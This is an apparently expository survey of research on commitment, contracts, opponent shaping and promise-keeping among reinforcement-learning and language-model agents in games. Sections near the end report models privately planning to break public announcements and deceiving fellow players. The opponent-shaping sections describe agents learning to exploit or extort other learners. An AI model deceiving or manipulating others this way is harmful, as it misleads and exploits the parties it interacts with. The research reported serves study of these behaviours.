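Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement learning agents sign contracts. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If nobody does, the environment makes the transfers automatically. Each agent remains free to choose its actions but cannot break the contract.

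In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract might require a defector to give the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns −1.5 instead of 0, while cooperating still earns −1. Against a defector, cooperating earns −1.5 and defecting earns −2. Both agents therefore cooperate if they have signed. Without the contract they would get −2 each, so both want to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, agents get the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that doesn't depend on threats an agent wouldn't carry out. But the agent proposing the contract can keep the entire gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. The guarantee can fail if more than one agent can make proposals.

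In the model, signing comes one step before play, so the agent discounts the rewards from play. Signing carries no penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, so any agent with γ above 0 has reason to sign. At γ = 0, the agent gives no weight to the game, so it has no reason to sign or to refuse. The model also allows payments at the moment of signing, so a proposer could exploit such an agent with a tiny early payment, as described earlier.

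Christoffersen and colleagues then trained groups of two, four and eight agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. In Cleanup, one of their environments, apples grow only while a river is clean. Agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning the river, so agents trained separately concentrate on eating, and the apples stop growing. A contract lets the eaters transfer reward to another agent for each piece of waste it removes.

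With contracts available, ordinary PPO agents reached or came close to the best total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two-agent Cleanup. They fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents can't judge a contract until they have learned how to play under it, and by then they may have settled on a poor one. Their method, MOCA, therefore splits training into two phases. For the first nine-tenths of training, the environment imposes contracts at random and the agents learn to play under each. The agents then keep that behavior fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In nearly every complex environment, total reward with MOCA matched or exceeded that of a single controller running all the agents.

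The agents did learn to bind themselves, but their choices were limited. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand, and the agents chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste.

### Proposals that bind only if everyone agrees

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, wanted a device that needs neither transfers of reward nor a menu of contracts. They divide each time step into three stages:

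1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan.
3. If every agent has committed, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If even one has not, nobody is bound, and each agent chooses an action independently.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent proposes to cooperate, refuses any plan in which it alone cooperates, and defects if there is no deal. Both then get −1. If one agent proposes to defect instead, the other refuses, and the first gets −2 at best. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to find the better one.

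Each agent learns three policies, one for each stage. An ordinary independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and learns only that some proposals earn more than others. In Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, an agent also calculates how changing its proposal would alter the other agents' willingness to commit, and how that would affect its own reward. Each agent has access to the others' policies in the centralised version of the method, and estimates them from the others' actions in the decentralised version.

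The method can optionally penalise an agent during training for proposing plans that would leave any participant worse off than acting independently. Zhu and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise the agent's self-interest, since the agent can still reject any deal. But the penalty means that the designer, and not just the agent's own reward, steers it towards proposals that others can accept.

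They compared their method with three others. In the first, independent PPO learners had no binding device. In the second, MOCA, agents could sign contracts that transferred reward. In the third, a mediator trained to maximise everyone's total reward recommended actions that agents could follow or ignore. They ran each method ten times from different random starting points.

In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using the new method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no deal. Their combined reward was −2, the best possible. The decentralised version reached the same result after larger swings. The mediator came second, although a variant with a constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Independent PPO and MOCA agents settled on mutual defection after a few rounds of training.

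Zhu and colleagues also used a game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares. Each square an agent advances earns it 1 per step and takes 2 per step from the other. If both advance as far as they can, each gets −3 per step, and if both stay at home, each gets 0. An episode lasted 16 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so even the last reward kept about 86 percent of its value. Only the agents with the three-stage device learned to stay at home.

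In a final game, two agents each choose to yield or press. If one presses while the other yields, the one that presses gains 2 and the other loses 1. Otherwise, both get 0. No one-step deal can help both agents, because one can gain only if the other loses 1, so agents limited to one-step deals get nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns pressing, which earns each an average of 0.5 per step before discounting.

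The device also protects its users, because an agent that learned by this method refuses a plan in which it alone would cooperate. A partner that always proposes to defect therefore gains nothing. Since everyone must agree, no agent can bind itself first and leave the rest to adapt, which rules out the commitment race. But this also means the experiments don't test commitments that need no one else's consent, such as those made by Schelling's house buyer or a driver who throws out the steering wheel.

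#### Free riders inside a deal

Tests with more agents suggest that a veto doesn't guarantee an equal split. Zhu and colleagues trained groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents on a public goods game, in which each agent decides whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half. The agents unanimously accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals. The groups' total rewards were about 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.7.

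If each agent can contribute at most 1 and the pot is shared equally, full contribution would bring totals of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. The two larger groups fell well short of this. In a group of five, each contributor gains 0.2 if there are four contributors but loses 0.1 if there are only three. In a group of ten, contributing is worthwhile with seven contributors but not with six. A deal therefore needs at least four contributors in the group of five and seven in the group of ten, which would bring totals of 2 and 3.5. The measured totals are close to these figures. Some agents may have learned to propose contributing nothing themselves, while the rest signed anyway because the deal was still better than none. Zhu and colleagues report only that most agents learned to contribute, so I inferred this explanation from the totals.

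### Why learners miss a deal that pays immediately

The failure of the independent PPO learners is weak evidence about commitment, because they had no way to commit. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game they played. Zhu and colleagues didn't report results for independent learners with the same three stages, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the commitment device from that of the learning method.

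The MOCA agents are more informative because they did have a binding device. In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract benefits the agents within the episode, so even a very short-sighted agent should have reason to accept one. Zhu and colleagues attribute the MOCA agents' failure to the lack of a well-chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. Christoffersen and colleagues had supplied both in their own Prisoner's Dilemma, and their agents reached full cooperation in groups of up to eight. Whether PPO agents learned to bind themselves seems to have depended more on how the designer laid out the options than on the agents' horizon.

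An independent learner could also go wrong in the three-stage game. Suppose that early in training both agents commit at random, so a plan binds them one time in four, and they defect otherwise. If the other agent proposes to cooperate, an agent averages −1.75 by proposing the same and −1.5 by proposing to defect. If the other proposes to defect, the averages are −2.25 and −2. Proposing to defect is better by 0.25 in both cases, so the learner drifts towards it.

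The advantage reverses once both agents have learned to refuse one-sided plans. Proposing to defect then always earns −2, while proposing to cooperate earns −1 whenever the other agent does the same. But cooperative proposals may be rare by then. If the other agent makes one only 5 percent of the time, proposing to cooperate gains 0.05 on average, which may have little effect on learning. A learner that accounts for how its proposal affects the other agent's willingness to commit can escape this trap.

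A binding offer can also go wrong when it is made to learners. *Game Manipulators* (2023) analyses outsiders who bind themselves to make payments that change the incentives in a two-player game. When the players were regret-minimising learners, they did not always settle on the equilibrium that theory predicts. In one case, the outsider would have done better to offer no contract.

An agent's failure to bind itself is therefore poor evidence that it is short-sighted, because it may value the later gain fully but never have found the deal that would produce it.

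### Horizons and binding devices

In the game of yielding and pressing, an agent's horizon could determine whether it accepts a plan to take turns. The agent that yields first loses 1 now and gains 2 at the next step. If it discounts the steps within the plan, yielding first is worth 2γ − 1 for each pair of steps, which is positive only if γ exceeds 0.5. The agent that yields second gets 2 − γ, which is positive at any γ. Two agents with γ = 0.3 could never agree on such a plan, because the one that had to yield first would veto it. At γ = 0.99, the value that Zhu and colleagues used, yielding first is worth 0.98 and yielding second 1.01, so the order hardly matters.

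Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor. No training experiment appears to have offered the same binding option to agents with different horizons and counted how often each kind took it. The turn-taking game would suit such an experiment well, since the calculation predicts that agents will refuse to be the first to yield once γ falls below 0.5.

The closest work either calculates the value of commitment without any learning or varies the horizon without offering a way to commit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates this value for a seller of a durable product that buyers value at between 0 and 1. A seller that can commit to one price charges 0.5 and earns 0.25. If it can't commit, buyers expect a price cut, and some wait for it. With two periods and a discount factor of 0.5, the seller then charges 0.45 in the first period and 0.30 in the second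 and earns 0.225, so the ability to commit is worth 0.025.

For other discount factors in the same two-period problem, commitment is worth nothing at 0, about 0.028 at two-thirds, 0.017 at 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.99. A moderately patient seller gains most from binding itself, as in Laibson's effort example. But the buyers share the seller's discount factor, so their patience accounts for part of the effect. Impatient buyers don't wait for price cuts, so the seller gains little from commitment. The *Survey* also runs the calculation for up to 200 periods, where the main effect is the one described by the Coase conjecture. The more opportunities a seller has to cut its price, and the more patient its buyers, the less it can earn without a commitment.

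*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varies the horizon for language-model agents that rely on reputation. The agents repeatedly decide whether to help one another and can gossip about what others have done. Most of the models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, and this pattern was clearest in models built for step-by-step reasoning. Because the agents were told the discount factor, the experiment tests how they respond to a stated horizon, not what horizon they acquired in training.

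*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that, even when no device enforces a contract, keeping it is an equilibrium for two sufficiently patient agents who interact forever and can always tell when one of them has broken it. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one breach ends cooperation for good. Cheating then raises an agent's payoff by 1 immediately and lowers it by 1 in every later round, so keeping the contract is worthwhile once γ reaches 0.5. Agents don't need this patience in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Christoffersen and colleagues, because the environment enforces every deal. An AI agent dealing with strangers would need either patience or an enforcer.

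### Steering a rival that is still learning

An agent that can't sign a contract may still gain from committing to a strategy if its rival learns from experience. Researchers call this opponent shaping. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment, while a shaper accounts for how its own play will change what the other player learns.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). When a LOLA agent considers changing its behavior, it adds the direct effect on its reward to the effect through the other player's next learning update. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the same two-part formula applies if the agent shapes its opponent's beliefs instead of the numbers that define the opponent's policy.

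In Chicken, suppose that both drivers start out going straight half the time. A driver who looks only at the direct effect has no reason to change, because going straight and swerving both earn 2. But if the shaper goes straight slightly more often, the naive learner will go straight slightly less often after its next update. If *x* is the shaper's probability of going straight and η is the naive learner's learning rate, that update changes the naive learner's own probability by η(1 − 2*x*). Each small increase in *x* therefore lowers the naive learner's probability by 2η times that amount. The shaper's payoff rises by 3 for each unit of that reduction, so its total incentive to go straight more often is 6η. As the shaper does so, the naive learner begins to yield, which gives the shaper a direct reason to go straight as well. The shaper ends up with 4 and the naive learner with 1.

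Two LOLA drivers are worse off, at least for a while. If they start identical and η is 0.1, each moves towards going straight 87.5 percent of the time. At that rate they usually crash, and their average payoff is about 0.6 each. Any small difference between them then grows until one yields. The result resembles Kokotajlo's commitment race, although neither driver has a binding device.

According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), LOLA learned tit-for-tat when it played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA needs to know the opponent's learning rule and relies on noisy calculations. It is also short-sighted in its own way, because it considers only its effect on the opponent's next learning update.

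Later methods optimise over a longer horizon. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (Lu et al., 2022) treats each episode as one step of a larger game, with the opponent learning between episodes. The shaper maximises its reward over the larger game and can learn by trial and error how its opponent changes. SHAPER (Khan et al., 2024) does the same with a single neural network that keeps its memory between episodes.

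### A language model that learns to exploit another

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for both players. The prompt described the game, and each player answered with a single token that stood for its action.

Each trial consisted of five consecutive 20-round episodes. The naive learner's prompt included only the last round, and the learner updated after every episode to increase its reward from those 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of every outcome so far in the trial, and the shaper updated only when the trial ended, to increase its reward over all 100 rounds. Neither player discounted reward within its own horizon, so their objectives differed only in how many rounds they covered.

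After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average payoff per round, using five independent runs for most entries.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this version of Chicken, both drivers get 2 if they swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The shaper therefore got almost exactly its Stackelberg payoff of 3. Two naive learners averaged 2, but in every run they settled on one driver always yielding to the other, so a naive learner got 3 in about half the runs and 1 in the rest. Against a shaper, it always got about 1.

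When two naive learners played each other, their starting habits decided who won. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes within the current episode but no long-term goal. It won 80 percent of the runs and averaged 2.60. When they changed the labels for the other player's actions, so that the other player began by going straight more often, this learner lost every run and got 1.00, so the extra information was not enough. Shapers won against opponents that started out swerving about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time, with averages between 2.95 and 3.00.

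In the other two games, the naive learner did worse than a rational but short-sighted player would have. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection earns each player 1 and mutual cooperation earns each 3. A player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting, and an agent with γ = 0 that best-responded would do so. The naive learner got 0.10 because it kept cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper had cooperated often enough early in training to teach the naive learner to cooperate, and then reduced its own cooperation in stages. In Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, choosing at random guarantees an average of 0, yet the naive learner lost nearly every round.

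A no-regret learner could not lose like this for long, so the exploitation in these two games results from a poor learning rule. Better learning would not help in Chicken, where a no-regret learner also yields.

How the shaper used its influence depended on its own payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its reward so that mutual cooperation earned it 6, both players learned to cooperate, and the naive learner averaged 2.86. In Stag Hunt, two players can hunt a stag together for 4 each or take a smaller, safer reward. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each in this game, while players in pairs that included a shaper averaged 3.96 each.

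These results come from one small model in two-player, two-action games without communication. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent but kept the naive learner's mostly fixed. In Chicken, the shaper's learning rate was usually a tenth of the naive learner's. A player that changes slowly looks much like a committed one to a rival that adapts quickly, so some of the shaper's advantage may come from the difference in learning rates. The control experiment, in which both players had the same learning rate, doesn't rule that out.

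The shaper also needs extensive contact with its opponent. It played the same opponent through five updates in each trial, for 200 to 300 rounds of training, and the opponent learned only from these games. A company that regularly retrained its purchasing agent on records of its dealings with one supplier would create similar conditions. If the company left the agent's parameters unchanged, the supplier would have no updates to steer.

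A fixed model can still adapt within a conversation, however, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows that this is enough for another agent to exploit it. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents, which taught it to identify its opponent during an episode and respond accordingly. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. The new agent's whole gain came within an episode, so even a designer who credits reward only within episodes could produce an agent that exploits others this way.

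In a follow-up to the same experiment, two of the extorting agents trained against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. Training in a mixed population of simple opponents and other learners also led to cooperation. The outcome may depend on the game. Mutual pressure is useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent that gives in cooperates, but in Chicken, two agents that refuse to give in crash.

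Later work has also tried to reduce what a shaper must know. LOLA and similar rules need the opponent's payoffs or learning rule, and methods that learn to shape by trial and error need retraining for every game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a program that discovers its own learning rule by playing against other learners and, once in use, doesn't need access to their policies. The paper tests the rule in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and other games. If such rules work across games, an exploiter would need much less preparation for each new victim.

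### Learners that retaliate

Some learners are harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, with a method called Advantage Alignment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about dividing items, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and defected against one that always defects. In a third game, about trust, they also avoided exploitation by agents given ordinary self-interested training. Those opponents are easier to resist than a shaper, which may cooperate for a long time before exploiting its opponent.

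*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out the formula behind the method. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term that, with one opponent, is

βγ × (the agent's discounted past advantages) × (the opponent's advantage from this action)

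where β sets the strength of the effect. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) If the agent has done well so far, the term reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the past advantages are negative, and the term reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. The agent therefore learns to return good and bad treatment, even if retaliating lowers its reward at that step.

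The added term depends heavily on the discount factor. The agent's advantage from the previous step enters with a weight of γ, and the whole term is multiplied by γ again, so its weight is βγ². With β = 1, that is 0.98 at γ = 0.99, 0.25 at γ = 0.5 and 0.01 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0, the term disappears and the agent becomes an ordinary naive learner. Setting γ to 0 to make an agent short-sighted would therefore also remove the term this method relies on to teach the agent to resist exploitation.

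## Tests of language models: time preferences, promises and binding contracts

In the training experiments, researchers set each agent's discount factor. A finished language model has no such setting, so other researchers have tried to infer from models' answers to prompts how far ahead they look. They have also tested whether models keep promises, sign contracts and exploit a rival that has already committed itself.

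### Choosing between sooner and later money

Psychologists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They usually fit the answers to a curve on which a reward *d* days away keeps 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value, so a higher *k* means less patience. The steep curve in the earlier $100 example has *k* = 1.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-question test of this kind. The models' values of *k* were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human value of about 0.013. At these rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth $88 to $95 to a model and about $72 to a person.

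An agent with a low *k* can still reverse its plans in the way described earlier. At *k* = 0.004, it takes $100 today over $110 in 30 days, but plans to wait for the $110 if both payments are a year further off.

The measured patience also depended on how the question was asked. When told to reason step by step before answering, a model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased, while one with 8 billion became oddly patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then wrote 960 prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small open model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Without a deadline, swapping the order had not changed its preference.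 Of the 30 models they tested, only some of the most capable, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, at least 95 percent of the time chose the payment that met the deadline. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompts, but adjusted only partly to who was deciding and where that person was. Mazyaki and colleagues also report that the models that reasoned correctly about time took a future-oriented view when making decisions as an AI.

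Even this last finding doesn't show that a model values its own later reward, because the money is hypothetical. If training rewarded answers that human raters found sensible, a model would earn its reward as soon as it advised waiting for the larger sum, so an agent with γ = 0 could give patient advice every time. This illustrates Xu and Hubinger's point that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. An impatient answer would be equally weak evidence of a short horizon, because the model may have learned from its training text how people usually answer.

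### Telling models how likely a game is to continue

Repeated games are more relevant to the question because a player's current move affects its own later scores. If a match ends after each round with probability *p*, the next round counts for 1 − *p* times as much as the present one, so telling a model *p* effectively gives it a discount factor.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which *p* was 10, 25 or 75 percent. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Before each move, the model received a prompt containing the payoffs, the value of *p*, the match so far, and instructions to maximise its total score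 and give its reasoning.

Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The expected totals against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects are as follows.

| Chance that the match ends each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
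| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

A player that values its later score therefore has reason to cooperate with such an opponent in the longer matches but not in the shortest ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models played differently as *p* changed and discussed the likely length of the match in their reasoning. Google's Gemini models adapted the most. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which hurt them badly when the other players were hostile.

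A model can mention the horizon without calculating with it. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each move, a Gemini model defected on the fourth move, reasoning that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". Its opponent was playing Generous Tit-for-Tat, which forgives one defection in ten. Even if Gemini had defected on the move before, cooperating from then on would have earned it 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for defecting to the end. Gemini couldn't see which strategy it faced, but the stated horizon alone didn't justify its choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of models and ending probability only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

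*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) instead varied what models knew about the end of the game. Two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Attacking is therefore better within a single period whatever the other agent does, so an agent with γ = 0 would attack immediately.

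Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, each played 20 games against copies of themselves under each set of rules. When the models were told that the number of periods was unknown, 65 percent of the games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. When they were told that there were exactly ten periods, all of them did. The program stopped after ten periods in both cases, so only the information differed. Models that knew the length reasoned backwards from the final period, but they attacked after 1.7 peaceful periods on average, whereas strict backward induction calls for an attack in the first.

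The 35 percent of games with an unknown end that stayed peaceful are harder to interpret. An agent might hold back because it valued the later periods, or because its training had made it reluctant to choose anything called "attack". The prompts ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, so it's impossible to calculate the discount factor that restraint would require.

### Announcements that bind no one

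Letting agents send messages in Chupilkin's game reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 percent, although an agent could promise restraint and attack anyway. Such promises, which game theorists call cheap talk, help only if the other side has some reason to believe them.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models keep such promises in games played once. The researchers wrote all the announcements, so that every model faced the same ones. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. Across nine models, six games and groups of three to five players, the models departed from the announcement 56.6 percent of the time on average. The rate was 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 29.4 percent for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, and between 54 and 67 percent for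 the other seven.

We can infer little from these rates about how far ahead the models look. In one of the games, three players each have five tokens and decide how many to put in a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token put in returns half a token to its owner, so a player who has promised all five gains 2.5 by keeping them. There is no later round in which a player could lose trust, so keeping the tokens is the better choice at every discount factor. The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and none of the models had chosen to make the promise.

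Models broke their promises 72.9 percent of the time when doing so could raise their own payoff without harming the group, but only 38.4 percent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. Another language model read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and rated how aware the player seemed to be of breaking its word. For most models, the reasoning usually either didn't mention the player's announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a breach.

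#### Plans to break an announcement

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion experiment, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, saw all the announcements, and chose what to do. Between rounds, each agent rated how much it trusted each of the others, and its next prompt included those ratings.

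The same model could be almost always truthful in one game and almost never in another.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, so a player gains little by misleading the others about their own effort. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, and each chooses between a cheap dish and an expensive one. Everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and everyone else gets 1.8.

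In the conditions with the most breaches, the model had already planned the breach privately more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which at least one player must accept a small loss to spare the group a large one. Only 4.5 percent of its breaches in that game followed its plan, and it usually decided to breach after hearing from the other players.

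The planning figures depend partly on the prompt, which asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public. That wording may encourage agents to give different answers. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

Agents can break their announcements in opposite ways, so a high breach rate alone doesn't show how they behaved. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and so earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00.

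Experience made some models more truthful but not more cooperative. When a single Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, or the reverse, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. An accurate announcement like this helps others predict what the speaker will order, but the speaker gives nothing up by making it, and the others have no reason to change their own orders.

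#### When only one side takes announcements seriously

Llama lost heavily when it played the dining game with other models. The table gives average payoffs per round for one Llama agent in a group of five.

| Llama's companions | Llama, announcing first | Companions | Llama, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

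Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpreted the announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as though they had committed themselves. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. The payoffs fit this account. If the companions always order the expensive dish, Llama gets −1.8 when it orders the cheap one and 2 when it orders the expensive one, while each companion gets 3.2 in the first case and 2 in the second. Llama's average of 0.82 then implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds, as does the companions' average of 2.37. In the group with Claude, both averages imply about 52 percent.

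Llama did worse when it announced last, because it had seen more promises by then and believed them. The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth, even though Llama saw after every round what the others had done. It was smaller in the other games, where one player's trust doesn't directly benefit the others. An agent that treats cheap talk as binding therefore gives its rivals much of the benefit of commitment without their having to commit.

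#### Messages and steadier play

Messages can also change how consistently a model plays. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play four repeated games with copies of themselves for ten rounds. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time. When each player could send a non-binding, one-sentence message before each round, the figure fell to 18.9 percent.

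Much of the switching had no strategic purpose. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions every round in 91.5 percent of its records. This happened even in Harmony, where the same action is always better. Messages also raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 per round, depending on the game, although play became less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story.

Without messages, these small models would struggle to build a reputation, because a rival can adapt to a player's stance only if it lasts. After sending a message, they could still change course without penalty, though their steadiness could look like commitment.

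### Contracts that models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes CT-Bench, a board game in which models decided for themselves whether to accept an enforceable bond. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of colored squares and pay a chip of the matching color for each square they enter. Each starts with 14 chips of its own color and 2 green ones, and scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over. The players may trade chips. In another version, they promise to pay for each other's moves onto particular squares, but can later break those promises.

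Before the game, the players may negotiate a contract, which takes effect only if they agree within eight turns of negotiation. In one type, the program automatically pays for the squares named in the contract, and a player that can't make a promised payment scores 0. In another, the contract stays in ordinary language, and at every turn a separate language model reads the negotiation to decide whether the contract covers a move. The third type transfers points at the end of the game from a player that reaches the goal.

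The points contract, much like the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes, changes what the other side wants to do. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone and score 70 points, while Blue gets 0 unless Red pays for two squares. Red would lose two chips, worth 10 points, so Red has no reason to help. But if Blue signs a contract to give Red 15 points when Blue reaches the goal, Red does better by paying and ends with 75 points, while Blue ends with 65.

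Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself. The models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

These models chose whether to sign a contract and on what terms, which is more freedom than most experiments allow. But the researchers supplied the negotiating stage, the forms of contract and the enforcement. As in Zhu and colleagues' three-stage game, neither player could bind itself alone.

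CT-Bench also doesn't test patience. Red's chips and the points it receives from Blue both count only in the final score, so discounting affects them equally. As with Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, any γ above 0 makes signing worthwhile.

### Facing a rival that has signed a contract

GT-HarmBench (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios that turn simple games into stories about arms control, medical trials and similar subjects. To test commitment, the researchers added a passage saying that the other party "has entered into a binding legal agreement with significant penalties" that commits it to a particular action. The model doesn't choose this commitment, which is always to the action that leads to the best joint outcome, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma or swerving in Chicken.

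In Chicken, this assurance led to more crashes. Games ended in a crash 6 percent of the time without it, 38 percent with the contract, and 26 percent with a non-binding message about the other party's intentions. Many models went straight when told that the other party would swerve. But each model was playing a copy of itself that had received the same assurance, and neither had signed anything. A real contract would have made one of them swerve, so the crashes result from the set-up.

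If the two sides chose independently and went straight equally often, a crash rate of 38 percent with a legal bond would mean that each went straight about 62 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent after a message and 24 percent without either. This suggests that the models gave a legal bond somewhat more weight than a statement of intent, and used both to their own advantage. The result also fits the warning about inflexible cooperation in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

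Cobben and colleagues never told a model that its rival was bound to go straight, so they didn't test whether models yield to a rival that has committed itself. Many models usually swerve anyway. Across 15 models, both sides swerved in an average of 77 percent of the Chicken scenarios without any added passage. By the earlier calculation, a bond is worth only about 1 against a rival that goes straight a quarter of the time. It would be worth more against a model that often refuses to swerve, such as Qwen3 8B, for which both sides swerved in only about a quarter of the scenarios.

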